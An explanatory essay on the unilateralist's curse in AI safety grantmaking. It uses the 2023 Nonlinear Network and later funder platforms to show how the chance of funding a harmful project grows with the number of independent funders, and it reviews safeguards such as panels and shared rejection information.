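# The unilateralist's curse in AI safety funding networks such as the Nonlinear Network

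## How the Nonlinear Network worked and why it drew criticism

The Nonlinear Network let people seeking money for AI safety work send one application to dozens of funders. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, launched it in April 2023. Critics objected that it made harmful projects more likely to get funding, because a project that careful grantmakers had turned down now needed only one funder to misjudge it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had already described the general problem and named it the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, harmful actions happen too often, because the most optimistic agent decides whether to act.

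### Who paid for AI safety work in early 2023

AI safety work covers research, policy and training meant to keep advanced AI from doing serious damage. In early 2023, much of the money for it came from a few funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) ranked the Survival and Flourishing Fund second. The fund, which gets most of its money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $13 million in its first round of 2023.

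The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which operated from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, gave smaller sums. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The LTFF was also less independent of Open Philanthropy than applicants might have thought. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its money in 2022 and employed its chair, Asya Bergal.

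Many private donors were "earning to give", meaning they had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate much of what they made. Several dozen private donors had spoken to Nonlinear, and a common complaint was that they wanted to fund good AI safety projects but did not know where to find any. Applicants also had trouble finding funders. Many knew of only one or two, some thought it was "LTFF or bust", and applicants often gave up after one rejection.

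Funding also became scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the FTX Future Fund, a major source of grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the fall in expected funding for longtermist work (work meant to benefit the far future, including AI safety) at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The LTFF responded by raising its funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar it required of a grant. Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

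### The Emergency Fund

Nonlinear first tried sharing applications in response to the FTX collapse. On 13 November 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered bridge grants of under $10,000 to Future Fund grantees whose funding was suddenly in doubt. The application form took less than ten minutes to complete. An intern commented under the announcement that, by 4 December, about 40 people had applied and Nonlinear had approved about ten of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants had needed an answer in under a week.

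Nonlinear had a small budget and asked other donors to help. The blogger Scott Alexander put it in touch with a few dozen. If applicants consented, Nonlinear put their applications in an online database that about 30 donors could read. It also opened a chat workspace where donors investigated applicants together. Some donors, including Alexander, read Nonlinear's recommendations and left the decisions to it, while others preferred to choose for themselves. The donors gave roughly $500,000 in total.

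Nonlinear concluded that sharing had possibly brought money to four times as many people, and raised ten times as much in donations, as it would have otherwise. This is Nonlinear's own estimate, made without a comparison group. Taken literally, it implies that Nonlinear would have moved about $50,000 alone, which is believable for an organisation of its size. It is harder to tell how much of the rest the grantees could not have found elsewhere. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were also possible sources, and Nonlinear sent people to them once its own applications had closed.

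The Emergency Fund made its offer to people the Future Fund had already agreed to support, so someone had evaluated and approved their projects. The 2023 network had no such filter, which is another reason not to apply the result to it.

### How the network ran

*Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application with the Nonlinear Network* (KatSpartz, Spartz and Spartz, 2023) announced the scheme on 12 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. This post gave the number of funders as about 30. A nearly identical post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave it as about 50, presumably because more funders had joined by then.

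Applicants filled in a form or, if they had already applied to another funder in effective altruism, pasted in that application. They could apply while still waiting for another funder's decision. Nonlinear accepted proposals for technical research, forecasting, field-building (bringing new people into AI safety) and other non-technical projects. Applicants could request from a few thousand dollars to several million. Nonlinear moved the deadline from 17 May to 24 May so that applicants could first meet the deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

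Funders also had until 24 May to apply to join, though neither launch post listed any entry requirements for them. Soon afterwards, each funder was to get access to a database of applications matched to their interests, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), forecasting or long shots. Funders decided independently what to fund, and could write to applicants directly or ask Nonlinear to help coordinate. In reply to a LessWrong reader, Nonlinear stressed that it made no funding decisions and only helped funders and applicants find each other.

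A funder who disliked an application did nothing. Nonlinear advertised this as a convenience, because donors would avoid a stream of sales pitches and the awkwardness of turning people down. But if a funder examined a project closely and decided it was dangerous, the database would not show that judgement unless the funder volunteered it. Kat Woods, one of Nonlinear's founders, said the organisation would probably set up channels where funders could discuss applicants.

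The network made it easier to apply for funding. According to Manifold Markets' notes on one student who used it, the attractions were a simple form and a more varied set of funders. The student had already started a project and had not thought about funding it until the network's deadline came up. Nonlinear encouraged such applicants, telling readers to have a low bar for applying because many funders accepted over half of the applications they received. That figure was somewhat high for the LTFF, whose acceptance rate Bergal and colleagues reported as 37.4%, or 50.0% excluding applications the fund rejected at first glance.

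Nonlinear has published no total for the first round, and there is no public record of a second. The Foresight Institute, an emerging-technology nonprofit, hosted a talk by Woods about the network and called the first round successful in its summary, without giving any sums. The summary also appears to credit Foresight with the initiative, which is a mistake. Woods planned later rounds with matching and quadratic funding, a form of matching that favours projects with many small backers over those with a few large ones. Someone later asked on LessWrong whether the network would run again, but nobody answered.

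### The objection

The organisers wrote in their launch post that they knew of "many valid critiques" and were keeping the text short so they could publish it. A reader raised one of those critiques in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking how Nonlinear would prevent projects with large downside risk from getting money. The reader said the LTFF might detect and reject such a project, while some members of the network might not.

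Woods gave several answers, including that the field needed more evaluators. She wrote that the donors were giving anyway and that the network only offered them more and better options. This is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, which concerns how many funders see each project, and the network was designed to increase that number. She also expected forum readers to harshly criticize any bad idea that somebody funded, but by then the money would have gone out. One participant in a parallel discussion doubted that small projects would attract such scrutiny, and thought that many poor ones might add up to real damage.

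The participants in that discussion had in mind several ways a project meant to make AI safer could do harm. Safety research that only appears to succeed can make AI products easier to sell without reducing the worst dangers. A clumsy campaign to slow AI development can provoke opposition that hurts a better campaign later. Rapid recruitment can fill a young field with people who reason badly about its problems, or increase excitement about AI and so speed up its development. A donor working alone in the evenings could easily miss these harms, none of which would show up in a project's accounts.

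The discussion had begun on Facebook, under a post in which Woods encouraged rejected applicants to keep asking. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* (Akash, 2023) reproduces some of the comments. The most important came from Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy. She agreed that evaluation is noisy and that good funders make mistakes. But she wrote that a rejected project might also be harmful, and that with enough funders to apply to, "eventually someone will fund the harmful project". In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected longtermist applications, though very far from all, seemed harmful in expectation rather than just poor value for money.

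Much of the argument depends on that last distinction. Suppose a funder's bar is 10 units of good per dollar, and it receives two applications, one with an expected value of 4 units per dollar and the other with an expected value of −4. The funder rejects both and may well send the applicants the same letter. If a second donor then pays for the 4-unit project, the money could at worst have done more good elsewhere. The project still does some good, and funding it was reasonable if the donor knew of no better option. If the donor instead pays for the other project, each dollar does 4 units of damage, in addition to the loss of whatever good it could have done elsewhere, and the damage falls on people who had no part in the decision.

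If every rejected application were of the 4-unit kind, showing them to 50 more funders could waste money but would do little other harm. Zabel claims that many are of the −4 kind, which grantmakers call net-negative projects. Each additional funder who sees one of those makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded.

A net-negative project also differs from one with "downside risk", the phrase in the original forum question, because a project can carry a real chance of doing damage and still be well worth funding on balance. Akash guessed that more than half of the policy and communications projects with high potential upside have non-trivial downside risks. A funder who rejected all of them would miss much of the best work in the field.

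Grantmakers often do not know which of the two kinds they have rejected. One commenter on *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* explained why, in a sketch he admitted was oversimplified. A grantmaker starts with a rough estimate of an application's value, and the range of uncertainty around it narrows as they read. Once the top of that range falls below the funding bar, they have no reason to continue, even though the project might still be anything from somewhat good to quite bad. A grantmaker can so be fairly sure that a quarter of all applications, to use the commenter's illustrative figure, are net-negative without knowing which ones. Zabel's statement about a "substantial fraction" could therefore be correct even if she would have hesitated to name most of those projects as net-negative.

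This is weak evidence because it is one grantmaker's impression. She gave no number or examples, and she was describing longtermist applications in general, of which AI safety is only a part. She also did not point to any rejected projects that had later found money elsewhere and turned out badly. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, thought that a good amount of what funders were already passing over was either net-negative in their view or had "pretty low upside". His comment does not confirm her impression, because it combines two kinds of rejection that the argument needs to separate. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for the same organisation, replied that some applications below the current bar were confidently net-positive and would have received money a year earlier.

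The LTFF's own figures support Larsen's point. If the higher bar would have excluded 28% of earlier grants, then by the spring of 2023 the fund was presumably rejecting projects like those it had recently funded. A rejection in May 2023 was therefore weaker evidence that a project was harmful than a rejection a year earlier. But the higher bar did not reduce the number of harmful applications, and those could now go to 50 funders as easily as the good ones.

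## How the chance of a bad grant grows with the number of funders

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a probability model of the problem that worried Zabel. A project has a true value to the world, V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of N funders forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and funds the project if the estimate is above zero. The funders' errors are independent of one another.

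### The formula

Suppose V* = −1. A funder will pay only if their error is greater than +1, which is what it takes to lift the estimate above zero. In general the error has to exceed −V*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is x or less (F is called the cumulative distribution of the errors). One funder then declines the bad project with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N funders decline with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The project gets money unless every one of them declines, so the probability that it gets money is

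P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As long as a big enough mistake is possible, F(−V*) is less than 1. As N grows, F(−V*)^N therefore approaches 0 and P approaches 1.

Economists already knew this pattern from auctions as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value and so to overpay. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes 48 auctions that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held among business students, selling jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01 because the winner was usually someone who had guessed much too high.

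A bidder who overpays loses their own money, but a funder's mistake in this model harms everyone. Such harm can occur even though all the funders want only the common good and their estimates are right on average. A bad grant would be more likely if the funders were optimistic. Pessimism would make one less likely, but Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that P still grows with N when funders lean towards caution, provided that some of them can still overestimate a grant's value by enough.

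### What the formula gives for one funder and for fifty

The paper mostly uses standard normal errors, which are drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. V* = −2 then means that the project's harm is twice the standard deviation of a funder's error. The paper shows its results in graphs, so the percentages below are new calculations from its formula, as are later ones given without an author's name.

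| True value of the project | 1 funder | 2 funders | 5 funders | 30 funders | 50 funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2% | 4.5% | 11% | 50% | 68% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4% | 6.5% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance at V* = −1 passes 50% with four funders. The formula gives 49.9% for four, so it actually takes a fifth.)

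A second funder greatly improves the chance that a good project, at +1, gets a grant, but further funders add almost nothing. The chance for bad projects keeps rising as more funders are added. Projects at −3 are still unlikely to be funded even with fifty funders, because at least one funder would have to overestimate them by three standard deviations. Projects at −2 go from very unlikely to be funded with one funder to more likely than not with fifty.

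Whether extra funders are worth having depends on the mix of projects. A later part of the paper assumes that true values also follow a standard normal distribution, so good and bad projects are equally common. A single funder who pays for every project they estimate to be above zero then achieves 71% of the value that someone who could see V* would. Two such funders also achieve 71%, because the second one's good and bad grants cancel out exactly. Five achieve 53%, and fifty achieve 11%.

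The case for having more funders is stronger when the mix of applications is better. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared hierarchies with organisations in which any one member can accept a project, and judged the conditions that favour the second arrangement to be more plausible. Nobody has measured the mix of applications in AI safety, which is a reason not to read the 11% as a forecast for that field.

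### Errors, lenient funders and different values

A reckless donor is a different problem from an unlucky one, although people who worry about the one donor who says yes often have a reckless donor in mind. With five funders, a project at V* = −1 gets money 58% of the time. If one of the five is replaced by someone who judges projects just as well as the others but funds any project they estimate above −0.5, the chance rises to 65%. The whole increase comes from that person's lower bar, since the number of funders and the size of their errors are unchanged.

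One participant in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* feared this. He was much less worried about established funders sharing a database than about entrepreneurs, with their usual appetite for risk, "throwing money at projects without concern for downsides". An entry requirement for funders could address that risk, but it would not reduce the 58% chance, which exists even when every funder is strict.

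Donors can also disagree about what counts as good. Replying to a reader of Nonlinear's announcement, Woods gave this as one reason for having many funders, since startup investors all want money, whereas people funding nonprofits may have different goals. The model leaves this out because it gives each project a single V* that everyone would accept if they could see it. Two donors might agree on everything a campaign to delay AI would cause and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one gives more weight to the medical advances it would delay. Better evidence would not resolve that disagreement. The donor who funds the campaign has made no mistake by their own values, although the other will consider the grant harmful.

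### How well the model fits a donor network

The formula assumes that all fifty funders read every application and judge it independently. Real donors are less independent because they read the same form, visit the same forums and may share the same blind spots. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of the fifty funds a project at −2 falls from 68% to 30%, which is still about thirteen times the chance with one funder.

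Research on ordinary grant review suggests that reviewers agree only weakly. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a summary of seven earlier studies in which the correlation between reviewers ranged from 0.00 to 0.50, with higher figures when the analysis covered the full range of applications and not just the best. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that most of the reviewer, application and procedural factors linked to agreement made only a small difference. Two reviewers can agree because both see a project's real merits or because both make the same mistake, so low agreement limits how much their mistakes can overlap. AI safety donors who talk to each other all year may well have more similar judgements than the Norwegian reviewers.

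Bank lending is a similar case, because a borrower whom one bank turns down can try the next. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) shows that if banks screen borrowers independently, the share of lending they lose to bad borrowers rises with the number of banks. If they all use the same screening, the number of banks makes no difference. In Shaffer's example, twenty banks that are each right 90% of the time lose as much per dollar lent as they would with a shared test that is right 53% of the time.

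Shaffer then looked at nearly 3,000 American banks in 1990 and found higher loan losses in cities with more banks. As the theory predicts, the effect showed up in commercial loans but not in consumer loans, for which banks draw on the same few credit bureaus, although he could not rule out other explanations. New banks in their third to sixth years had roughly double the loss rate of established ones, which fits the idea that a new lender inherits a backlog of people whom other lenders have rejected. A new donor network could start with a similar backlog. Higher losses don't necessarily mean that having more lenders is bad, because in Shaffer's model the banks' total profit can rise along with their losses if there are enough good borrowers.

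Few donors will read every application in a database. Nonlinear planned to match applications to each funder's interests, and if ten of the fifty funders read a particular one, the chance that a project at −2 is funded is 21%. A forum reader also suggested that donors might hold back because they expected someone else to pay, which would reduce the chance of funding for good and bad projects alike. Hasty reading raises the chance of a bad grant. If skimming doubles the size of a donor's errors, a project at −2 becomes as hard to judge as one at −1.

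Some projects also need more than one donor. With fifty funders and V* = −2, the chance that at least two say yes is 32%, and the chance that at least three do is 11%. Needing several donors protects less as the network grows. With a hundred funders, the chance of at least three yeses is 40%. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied groups that accept a project once a set number of members approve it. They proved that the best number of approvals to require rises with the size of the group, though by less than one for each new member. The number of donors a project needs depends on its budget, so it does not automatically rise as the network grows.

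It is also unclear how often a project needs several donors. Woods said the most common funding gap she saw was a project that had received some of the money it needed but not all, which suggests that donors often fund projects in part. On Manifund, a funding website, four regrantors (people who give away money on a platform's behalf) together gave $115,000 to keep the training organisation Apart Research going, but one of them gave $100,000 of it. For the small grants that many individuals want, one willing donor may be enough.

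### Were the donors giving anyway?

The chance of a bad grant depends on how many donors read each application, which Woods's reply that the donors were giving anyway leaves out. Suppose someone with a project with a value of −2 would have reached two funders without help. By the formula, their chance of getting money would have been 4.5%. If fifty donors read the application instead, the chance is 68%, even though those fifty people had the same money to give before.

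Her other point, that the network gives donors better options, is stronger than it may sound. The model's funders support every project they rate above zero. Real donors have limited money, and one choosing from a hundred applications can set a much higher bar than one who hears about three from friends. If all fifty donors raised their bar from zero to about 1.1, the chance of funding the project at −2 would fall back to roughly 4.5%, the same as with two funders whose bar is zero. So the network could in principle have offset its own risk, but only if it listed many good applications and its donors had too little money to fund them all. Nonlinear has not published the figures that would show whether this happened.

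Woods also doubted that many applications are net-negative. She wrote that if you asked 100 informed and well-meaning people in effective altruism about an idea, rarely would more than half think it net-negative. If estimates are right on average, 84 of those 100 people would rate a project with a V* of −1 as harmful. So if Woods is right, very few applications have a V* much below zero, and the number of donors who see them matters little. Woods and Zabel could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the network, because they disagree about how many bad projects there are.

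The harm from a bad grant also depends on what happens after it is made. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He gave early drug discovery as an example of where it does not. A researcher who finds a promising molecule should pass it on despite a warning about side effects, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thought the curse matters most where such protection is missing, namely with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories.

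Individual grants vary in how easily others can limit the harm. A funder can easily decline to renew a student's six-month salary for interpretability research, and other researchers can ignore a bad paper. Nobody can step in later to stop a public campaign that turns legislators against AI safety, so the number of people able to launch one matters much more.

### Raising one's own bar

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which agents who could act alone should do so less readily, by enough to cancel the curse. They discuss sharing information and voting as ways to do this, but one method requires no communication. A donor's decision to fund a project matters only if all the other donors decline, because otherwise the project gets its money anyway. The donor should therefore estimate the project's value on the assumption that all the others have looked at it and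 declined. This estimate is lower than the donor's first one, so the donor should require a higher first estimate before paying, just as sensible bidders at auctions reduce their bids for the same reason.

The size of the adjustment depends on the number of funders. When errors and true values both follow a standard normal distribution, the paper gives a best bar of 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four. Extending the calculation to fifty gives about 2.2. If all fifty use that bar, a project with a true value of −1 gets money about 3% of the time, and one with a true value of +1 gets it over 99% of the time. The fifty funders then achieve 91% of the value that perfect knowledge would bring, compared with 71% for a funder working alone. In this model, a large network picks projects better than a single funder does if its members know how large it is and set their bar to match.

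That condition is hard to meet because a donor has to know how many others will seriously consider the same project, how large everyone's errors are, how far those errors overlap and what the typical application is worth. A wrong guess can lead a donor to reject good projects. If a donor sets a bar of 2.2 because fifty people have access to the database, but nobody else reads the application, the donor will fund a project worth +1 only 11% of the time.

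The donor also has to know what the others are doing. If just one of the fifty still funds any project it estimates to be above zero, the chance that the project at −1 is funded rises from 3% to 18%. One funder's low bar is a reason for others to raise theirs. When there are two funders and one uses a bar of zero, the best bar for the other is 0.84 rather than 0.54, because a rejection from a funder with such a low bar is stronger evidence against the project. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that once everyone follows the best shared strategy, no one can improve the outcome by changing only their own. The proof requires agents with identical preferences and equal chances of seeing any piece of evidence, and a mixed group of private donors meets neither condition.

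The results are also much less impressive when donors have only a vague sense that a project is good or bad. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a case with 15 agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If every agent with a good impression acted, a bad project would go ahead 99% of the time. If none did, their inaction would carry no information, so each would have a reason to act. The solution is for each agent with a good impression to act at random with a probability of about 15%. A bad project then still goes ahead about 43% of the time, and a good one fails to happen about 18% of the time. The fifty funders with a bar of 2.2 did far better because they could tell an outstanding project from a promising one. Estimates of AI safety projects are often too rough to make that distinction.

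People are not good at making this adjustment by instinct. Thaler reports auction experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which groups of three to five bidders made money, while groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction when correct bidding would have earned them $4.68. Bidders in the larger groups became more aggressive when they should have become more cautious. In a related experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students. Donors do not have to outbid anyone, so they have one less reason to be too aggressive. But Kagel and Levin's bidders saw their profit or loss after every round, while a donor to AI safety may never learn whether a grant did harm.

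## What funders know about each other's rejections

The formula for P assumes that all funders have the same information and make errors of the same typical size. In practice, applicants often approach funders one after another, and an early funder may know something that a later one does not. Projects still seeking money tend to be worse than they look, because better-informed funders have already declined them. This adverse selection adds to the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic donor may simply not have heard what the others know.

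Knowing about earlier rejections can make a large difference even when the earlier funders have no special information. Bostrom and colleagues assume a mix of projects in which half are net-negative. If a funder declines everything they estimate to be below zero, 75% of the projects they decline are net-negative. Among projects that four such funders have all declined, the figure is 97%, but a fifth donor who reads only the application form doesn't know about those rejections. A funder who declines everything they estimate to be below 1 also turns away many good projects, so only 62% of the projects they decline are net-negative.

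### What the LTFF's grantmakers had found out

Linch Zhang, who evaluated grants for the LTFF as a volunteer and occasional contractor, published anonymised examples of applications in August 2023. One was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from community members, but after reading it closely, Zhang and colleagues could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Another came from an academic seeking money for what the application called a new line of research. None of the fund's grantmakers knew the field, so Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who said the idea was a common line of inquiry there.

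Another applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but the LTFF had funded their research before and received no results, not even negative ones, and no explanation. In another case, Zhang saw that a different grantmaker had rejected the project, asked why, and was told that the project's leader had serious problems with professional competence, in a field where clumsy work could do damage.

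A careful donor might have seen through the buzzwords or found a scientist to consult. But they could not have learned about the missing results or the doubts about the project's leader from reading, because only the earlier funders knew about them.

Many of Zhang's examples later got money from other grantmakers or private donors, as Zabel had warned harmful projects would. Zhang does not say whether any of them did harm, and only some of the cases point to possible harm rather than wasted money. Zhang also chose them partly because they involved downside risks or were otherwise interesting, and wrote that the LTFF mostly rejected projects because the expected results did not justify the cost. So the examples show that funders sometimes pay for projects that a better-informed funder has declined, but not how often this happens.

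### What a check with other funders can change

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026), a post advising a new grantmaker, calls adverse selection extremely important and treats it mostly as a winner's curse. Stein-Perlman recommends checking with the grantmakers and experts who might know more. He adds that the donor will not always fully understand their view, because parts are secret or would take too long to explain.

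In the model, learning other donors' estimates can reverse a decision to fund. Suppose a donor estimates a project's value at +1. If true values and errors are both standard normal, the donor should expect a true value of only +0.5, because on average half of such an estimate is error, but that is still enough to fund the project. The donor then learns that four others, whose judgement is equally good, gave estimates averaging −0.5. The five estimates add up to −1. Dividing by six, because the prior counts as one more estimate of zero, gives an expected value of −0.17, so the donor should decline.

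One well-informed grantmaker can have the same effect as those four. An estimate's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error, so if the grantmaker's errors are half the size of the donor's, the grantmaker's estimate of −0.5 gets four times the weight and also brings the expected value down to −0.17. Asking the one funder who has worked with an applicant may therefore be more useful than asking several who have not.

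It helps a donor to learn the other funders' estimates and not just their decisions. If the donor hears only that four funders with a bar of zero said no, the expected value falls to −0.54, which is lower than the estimates justify, because funders who decline have usually made estimates well below −0.5. The donor also needs to know whether the refusals were independent. If three of the four funders copied the first, the donor has only one refusal to take into account, and the expected value is +0.06, just high enough to fund the project.

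Real rejections are even harder to interpret. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Scott Alexander told unsuccessful applicants to his grants programme that a rejection did not necessarily mean he disliked their project. With 656 applications to judge, he sometimes could not find anyone qualified to evaluate one. In other cases, the project suited another funder better, or a reviewer feared that someone might misuse the work if it succeeded. Only the fear of misuse should worry the next donor much, but an outside donor can't tell which rejections were made for that reason.

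### Why rejections stay private

Some of what grantmakers know came to them in confidence, and Zhang thought it would often be unethical to publish it. Writing up reasons also takes time. The LTFF was too stretched even to give its own applicants much feedback, which it ranked below making faster decisions and having more people read each application. Public criticism from a large fund can look like bullying, and applicants who expected it might not apply. Zhang also worried that other funders would copy the LTFF's highly subjective verdicts, making one judgement look like several.

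A grantmaker who gives negative feedback also takes a personal risk. One participant in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* said they would gain nothing from giving it, and the applicant might hate them for it. The risk grows with the number of funders who can read the comment, since any of them might pass it on.

Grantmakers often do not know whether a project they rejected is harmful, because they stopped evaluating it once it was clearly below the bar. A responsible grantmaker would want to be fairly sure before giving a warning that could end someone's project, which requires more work on an application they have already decided to reject. That work helps other funders but takes time away from the grantmaker's own grants.

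Donors could learn about some rejections by asking privately, but according to Zhang they often do not think to, and applicants often do not mention earlier rejections. Some donors had funded projects because they were sure the LTFF would, when it had already rejected those projects. Warnings can also be mistaken, and Zhang found that worries about one applicant were unfounded.

### Four proposed safeguards

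Woods thought that the discussion channels she planned might even weaken the curse, because funders then had difficulty finding out what others thought of an application. Discussion could also reveal risks that the big funders had missed, or show that one of their fears was unfounded. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues call collective deliberation, in which everyone who could act shares data and reasoning before anyone does. They warn that it can be slow and costly, that the parties may not know who the others are, and that people often still disagree after a full briefing. The larger problem for a donor network is that the channels depend on grantmakers volunteering criticism, which they have good reasons not to do.

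The participant who feared reckless entrepreneurs proposed instead a trusted third party, a person or organisation that would know every proposal funders had rejected. A donor considering a project could ask the third party to put them in touch with whoever had turned it down. Only donors with a reason to hear the criticism would then receive it, and risk-tolerant donors would not get a list of every project seeking money. Funders would have to report all their rejections, including those they gave little thought. The main weakness is that asking is voluntary, and the donor most likely to fund a harmful project is probably one who sees no need to ask.

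The commenter who had described how evaluations stop early had two further ideas. One was to let each funder who read an application anonymously rate it as probably beneficial or probably net-negative, or decline to give an opinion. The network would display the balance and remove the project once it seemed likely enough that most funders would call it harmful. Anonymity protects funders' reputations, and a rating takes seconds. But the ratings may come too late, as the commenter recognised. If the network removed a project with a value of −1 only after five donors had rated it, and each could pay immediately, there would be a 58% chance that at least one had already paid. A waiting period would prevent this but would slow down grants.

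The commenter also proposed a panel of three randomly chosen evaluators who would read each application before any donor saw it. If all three thought it net-negative, the network would not pass it on. He suggested that a split vote could go to a second panel. The model gives the chance that a panel blocks a project under different rules, assuming any second panel decides by majority.

| Rule for blocking a project | Project at −1 (should be blocked) | Project at +1 (should go through) |
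|---|---|---|
| At least two of three call it net-negative | 93% | 7% |
| All three call it net-negative | 60% | 0.4% |
| All three do, or they split and a second panel votes against it | 97% | 3% |

Without a panel, a project at −1 that fifty donors see is almost certain to be funded. A majority panel cuts that chance to about 7%, whatever bar the donors use, whereas raising one's own bar works well only if nearly everyone does it. The second panel makes the result more accurate in both directions, but about 40% of projects at −1 or +1 would need it.

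Part of the panel's appeal is that its members have to say whether a project is harmful, which grantmakers usually leave open. This takes a lot of reading, since a round with 581 applications, the number one platform received in 2026, would need 1,743 separate evaluations before any second panels. Shared blind spots are a smaller problem than one might expect. If half of the variance in the panellists' errors is common to all three, a majority still blocks the project at −1 about 88% of the time.

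A random panel does much less about adverse selection. Three strangers reading an application could not have known that a past grant had produced nothing, or that another grantmaker doubted the leader's competence. The third party can pass on such private facts, but it does not correct the judgement of a donor who hears them and funds the project anyway. The two could work together if the panel could question earlier funders before voting.

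Panels and ratings resemble the paper's proposal that everyone able to act should hold a majority vote and accept the result. Such a vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one very optimistic donor cannot decide the outcome. In the paper's example with five agents, it does almost as well as perfect knowledge would. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for giving a vote to people who decided against an initiative early on and so never became able to carry it out, and for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead regardless. A donor network would have trouble with the second group, because those donors can write to an applicant and pay from their own bank accounts, whatever a database displays.

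### What funders were using in 2026

By 2026 several platforms shared far more information than the Nonlinear Network had planned to, but only one of the three described here had a procedure specifically for potentially harmful projects.

The most public effort to share this information was grantmaking.ai, a database of AI safety projects. Its founders wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, published in April 2026, that experienced grantmakers shared their views in private conversations that new funders never heard. They planned profiles that could include an applicant's status with other funders, along with public reviews and endorsements. When a reader asked about downsides, a team member acknowledged that poor-quality reviews could make net-negative projects more likely to get money. The team had not yet decided how to handle negative comments but was considering showing them only to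 verified funders. By the launch in June, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, funders could ask for access to private comments from reviewers and from each other. The team considered hiding reviewers' private scores from one another, which would have kept their judgements more independent, but decided against it for the first round.

That round drew 581 applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared the $1 million. The organisers had said they wanted to be careful about potential harms, but these totals do not separate harmful applications from weak or unsuitable ones. Endorsements screen for quality, so a project without one may be dangerous or merely unimpressive. A donor browsing the other 347 that passed the first screen would therefore learn little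 about which to avoid.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that helps carry out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, set up a check for harm. It can refuse to facilitate a grant, and says it is most likely to do so when it thinks the downside risks outweigh the benefits (SFC, 2026). In 2026 it invited outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants, to help with cases where people disagreed about the balance of good and harm. Nine took part, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, two research nonprofits.

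The arrangement addresses several of the reasons for silence. SFC asks the organisations directly about potential harm, and it usually shows the fund's evaluators only the number of positive and negative opinions. Only SFC's staff and the funders see individual answers. Because SFC looks for organisations that work in the same area as the proposed grant, they may know things about an applicant that a random panel would not, but they may also be the applicant's rivals or share their field's blind spots.

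The panel's opinions are not binding, although SFC first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. SFC later called this a miscommunication. Manifund quotes SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, as saying that the 2026 process caused confusion and delays, and that SFC did not facilitate some grants that the fund's evaluators had recommended. A check that can stop a grant will sometimes overrule people who have studied the project and may well be right about it.

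Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, took the opposite approach to blocking. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, though evaluators can restrict a sensitive evaluation to a smaller audience. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and the platform encourages them to comment on each other's reasoning and debate disagreements. This is collective deliberation on a large scale. Manifund counted fifteen confirmed evaluators in November 2026, and the site's estimate for first-round grants was about $45 million.

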